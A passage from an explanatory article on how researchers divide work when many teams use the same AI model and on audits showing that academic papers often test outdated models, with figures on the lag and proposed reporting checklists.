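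*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, examines how a community of scientists should divide its work. Each extra scientist who adopts a method raises its chance of success by less than the one before, so a community usually does best if some people pursue a less promising method. Nobody would pursue it if they all simply chose the method most likely to succeed. But scientists who also want credit will spread out, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize with a crowded method. Kitcher concluded that ambition can divide the work better than a pure concern for truth.

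A small example shows how well credit does this. Four teams can each work on problem A, worth 10 points, or problem B, worth 6, and each team solves its problem with probability 0.5. By the same arithmetic as for software bugs, n independent teams solve a problem with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Two teams on each problem give an expected total of

10 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.75 = 12.0

and three on A with one on B give

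10 × 0.875 + 6 × 0.5 = 11.75

Teams that solve the same problem share its points equally. The last two columns of the table give each team's expected credit if the teams are independent.

| Teams on A and B | Expected total, independent teams | Expected total, teams that succeed or fail together | Credit per team on A | Credit per team on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 9.38 | 5 | 2.34 | – |
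| 3 and 1 | 11.75 | 8 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 12.00 | 8 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.25 | 8 | 5.00 | 1.75 |

The 2–2 split is best for the community, but it doesn't last. A team on B expects 2.25 points and would expect 2.92 as the third team on A. After it moves, nobody gains by switching, so the teams settle at 3–1. The community loses only 0.25 points, or 2%.

If the teams use the same model in much the same way, they may succeed or fail together. Any split that covers both problems then yields 8 points (10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5), and the extra teams add nothing.

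Credit also guides teams less well when they succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a third problem, C, worth 3 points, which a team also solves with probability 0.5. A team alone on C expects 1.5 points, while each of three teams on A expects 5/3, or about 1.67. All three stay on A, although two of them add nothing to the chance of solving it, and the community expects 8 points instead of 9.5, a loss of 16%. If the teams' successes were independent, the loss with C added would still be 2%.

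Real teams fall between these extremes, and the example leaves out the effort an attempt takes. That effort has fallen, which probably explains much of the convergence in July. Ananth described the general attitude to a new open problem: "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". When a first try takes an evening, many people will make one before asking who else is working on the problem.

### Announcements, registers and merged papers

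Teams could announce what they are working on. If Ragavan had done so after the talk, Ananth and Sahai could have chosen another question. But everyone with the same model would then know which question to try, so a team that expects rivals to need only a few days to answer it has good reason to keep quiet. Publishing a hash, as Anthropic did for its undisclosed bug reports, would establish who was first, but other teams would still not know to avoid the question.

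A shared register that lists only open problems might cause duplication, as the Simons Institute talk did when it drew two teams to one question. A register would have to record who is trying which problem with which model, and remove entries when a team stops working. Its users would also have to trust one another not to treat it as a list of easy targets.

Publishing failures is more promising, as long as teams include the prompts and the budget, as in elicitation experiments. Sol Ultra did not have a complete proof after five rounds with Ragavan. A team that stopped there would have reported a failure, but the partial results would have shown the next team that the model was making progress.

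Any measure that keeps a second team away from a problem also removes an independent check. That check matters less for the proof itself than it used to. Ragavan released code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that covers the scheme's correctness and security but not its efficiency. However, Lean can't check a claim about what a model can do. If Ananth and Sahai had not worked on the problem, there would have been only one known success, and nobody could have distinguished Sol Ultra's ability from Ragavan's steering.

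In the example with problem C, such a check means giving up the 1.5 points that the second team would have earned on C. That loss is reasonable for a few problems chosen to test a new model, where two teams work on each without contact until both have finished, but not for every open problem.

Merging papers avoids this drawback because it happens after both teams have finished. The joint paper keeps both proofs of the lemma that the teams had proved differently, and it uses Ragavan's larger set of keys, which gives the tighter bound. It also credits all three researchers and states that the two teams worked independently. A merger can't recover the time that both teams spent on checking and writing, but readers have one paper to read instead of two.

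Researchers' work can show what a model can do only if they disclose how they used it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs, warns that if AI-assisted results earn less recognition, authors may describe their work selectively or keep their best ideas away from the models. Both July papers named the model and described its part in the work. Otherwise, the episode would have looked like an ordinary near-tie between cryptographers, and nobody would have learned anything about Sol Ultra from it. Access to models is also uneven. AISI, through its alignment project, and the Simons Institute supported Ragavan's access to ChatGPT Pro, and Broadbent worries about a divide between "haves and have-nots".

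## Thousands of papers on superseded models

The cryptographers who used Sol Ultra did so within weeks of its release, when it was one of the strongest models on sale. But most academic papers that measure AI capabilities test models that newer ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind the tested models were in papers published from 2022 to early 2026.

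### How the audit measured the gap

The two researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers with terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" in the title. They had 112,303 records after removing duplicates and non-English papers. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the titles and abstracts and kept papers that tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, along with a large catch-all group.

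For each paper, the researchers took the strongest model it tested and looked up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared this with the best model that the public could use at the time of the test:

gap = index score of the best public model − index score of the best model in the paper

They could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers. When a paper didn't state its test date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

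Suppose a paper published on 1 November 2025 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0. The assumed test date is 5 May, when the best public model was OpenAI's o3, at about 147.1 according to Epoch AI, so the gap is about 5 points. If the researchers had actually run the test in early March, soon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the best model would have been o1, at 142.7, and the gap would have been under 1 point.

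### Results

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor compare this with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart.

They also measured the gap on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers and models get Elo ratings. The median gap was 94 points. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the best public model's answer about 63% of the time.

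On Epoch's index, the gap between the best public model and the models in papers grew by about 4 points a year. The best public model's score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

Many papers also left out information needed to interpret their results. Of the 4,766 papers for which the researchers could get machine-readable full text, only 18.4% gave a test date. Of the 524 that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication.

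The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates.

| Papers | Assumed test date | Median gap, index points |
|---|---|---|
| All | Day of publication | 14.84 |
| All | 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| All | One year before publication | 3.83 |
| The 746 that state their test date | None needed | 3.52 |

The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress and 3.52 points is about three months.

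The 180 days cover only the usual time from submission to publication, but authors also need time to analyse their results and write. Many tests therefore probably took place earlier than the researchers assumed, so 10.45 is probably too high for the gap on the day of the test. The 746 papers aren't a random sample, because medical papers state their test date much more often than coding papers. The true median probably lies between the two figures. The gap widened by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumption about dates.

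The first row of the table matters more to readers. On the day the median paper appears, the model it studies is almost 15 points behind the best one available, which is about a year of progress.

### Older models, lower tiers and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the lag into three parts and illustrate them with an invented paper, to avoid singling out real ones for criticism. In their example, researchers in 2026 give GPT-4o mini written descriptions of patients and ask for a diagnosis, without worked examples, reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

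Part of the gap comes from the model's age. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and by the spring of 2026 the public could use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another part comes from its tier, because GPT-4o mini is the small, cheap version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In 4,014 of the audited papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That figure is less reliable than the overall gap, because a few pairs of models account for much of it and the median difference on another index was zero.

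The third part is the settings. The invented paper doesn't name the exact model version or describe the software around it, so nobody can judge how large the elicitation gap was. Readers can look up a model's age and tier, but not settings the paper omits. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine settings each independently lowered a model's score by 10%, it would keep 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its score. The true loss may be smaller because the effects of real settings overlap. For example, longer reasoning can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

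Real papers show the same problems. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study included GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model.

### Publication delay

A paper can test a current model and still be out of date when it appears. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated how old the newest model in each of 40 papers was when the paper appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. One paper appeared three days after a journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Iacono chose the papers by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so these figures don't describe the whole literature.

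*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used a much larger set of 11,628 medical research records to measure the time between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. The median age of the models tested was 21 months in randomised trials, the strongest kind of medical evidence, and 3 months in preprints.

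Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in randomised trials to the choice of model, not the time it takes to run a trial. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. Among papers on families that developers were still updating, the trials were no further behind than other studies.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 22 trials tested a family that was still receiving updates, and the comparison doesn't distinguish a poor choice of model from a slow trial. A team that chose ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was new, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued family.

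### What the audit leaves open

A paper's conclusions may still be true even if it tested a model far behind the best one available. The newest models might also fail at the invented paper's diagnoses, and only rerunning the test on them would show whether they do. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests.

Their data also don't show why authors chose their models. The researchers suggest cost, slow peer review and reporting habits that predate reasoning models as possible reasons. They had planned to use authors' affiliations as a rough measure of access, but didn't have the data. They tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI rely on weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference.

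Two people who read the same 177 papers agreed on the main model in only 72% of them. The researchers' plan required them to stop and fix the problem, but they did not. They later switched to a fixed rule that takes the highest-scoring model in each paper. Taking the lowest-scoring one instead raises the median gap to 14.01 points.

Many authors identified the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many models. The audit counted these papers as tests of GPT-3.5, an early model. By that rule, 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. When the researchers instead guessed the model from each paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

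### Reasons to test older or cheaper models

Cost is the simplest reason. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company. Repeated runs add to the expense. Researchers without access to the strongest models, or the money to use them, may have to test an older model or none at all.

A cheap model may also be the right one to study. Schools and law firms often have good reasons to choose cheaper models, and they would learn little about the product they use from a test of the best model. Results from an older model are sometimes easier to reproduce. Anyone who has saved a model with public parameters, such as Llama 3, can run the same version years later, while a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

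Some findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. According to Axios, an Oxford University study found that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, objected that the study had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. His objection applies more to the error rate, which a better model could change, than to the finding about users. People may describe their symptoms just as badly to a new model, although a better one might ask for the missing details. Iacono similarly expects claims about accuracy or rankings to become outdated much faster than findings about trust or working habits.

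Findings that a model can do something are also more likely to hold for later models than findings that it can't, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. A paper that reports a failure therefore needs to use a recent model or limit its conclusion to the model it tested.

None of these reasons justifies testing one old model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. They also don't explain why so much of the work went to the same model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 2,070 records of medical papers that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, and the median age of the model at publication was two years. Another such paper could still confirm an earlier result, but only if both teams reported enough detail to compare their tests. Since then, the most-named model family's share of mentions has fallen from 72% in early 2023 to 25% in mid-2026, and the number of families named has risen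 from 5 to 37.

### Reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for authors to report the exact model version, the test dates, why they chose that tier, the reasoning effort, the tools and scaffold, the prompts and the number of runs. Authors would also use it to check that their conclusions match their evidence.

Journals would reject a paper without review if it didn't state the exact model version, didn't state whether reasoning was on, or made a claim that didn't fit the model's tier. For example, a paper on a small model could describe what a cheap product does, but not what the best AI can do. The researchers estimate that these three core items would take about two sentences. They have also built a website, FrontierLag, that reports how far behind a given paper's model was.

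The checklist's core items don't include the test date, although missing dates caused most of the uncertainty in the researchers' own results. Under a separate specification of the checklist, journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The second seems better, because a date lets readers work out which stronger models existed at the time.

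The researchers opened a 60-day comment period with the paper's first version in May 2026, but no journal or research group appears to have published a response. A competing checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), had come out in February as an international consensus guideline. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that the older medical guidelines cover clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic tools, but not the ordinary paper that tests an existing model on a set of questions. They would prefer to see their checklist's items added to those guidelines.

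Experience with existing guidelines suggests that a checklist achieves little unless journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for clinical trials, already requires trials to report the version of the algorithm. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version, an access date or a similar detail, though their count comes from catalogue records and some trials may have given it in the full text. An earlier review of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 97% gave the version but only 51% gave the date of the queries.

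Better reporting would make old results easier to interpret, and other proposals aim to get newer models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to the strongest models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced partway through. Iacono considers a full rerun after every release too costly and would repeat only the tests whose conclusions depend on having a current model. Researchers had clearly rerun tests on a newer model for only three of the 40 papers in that audit.
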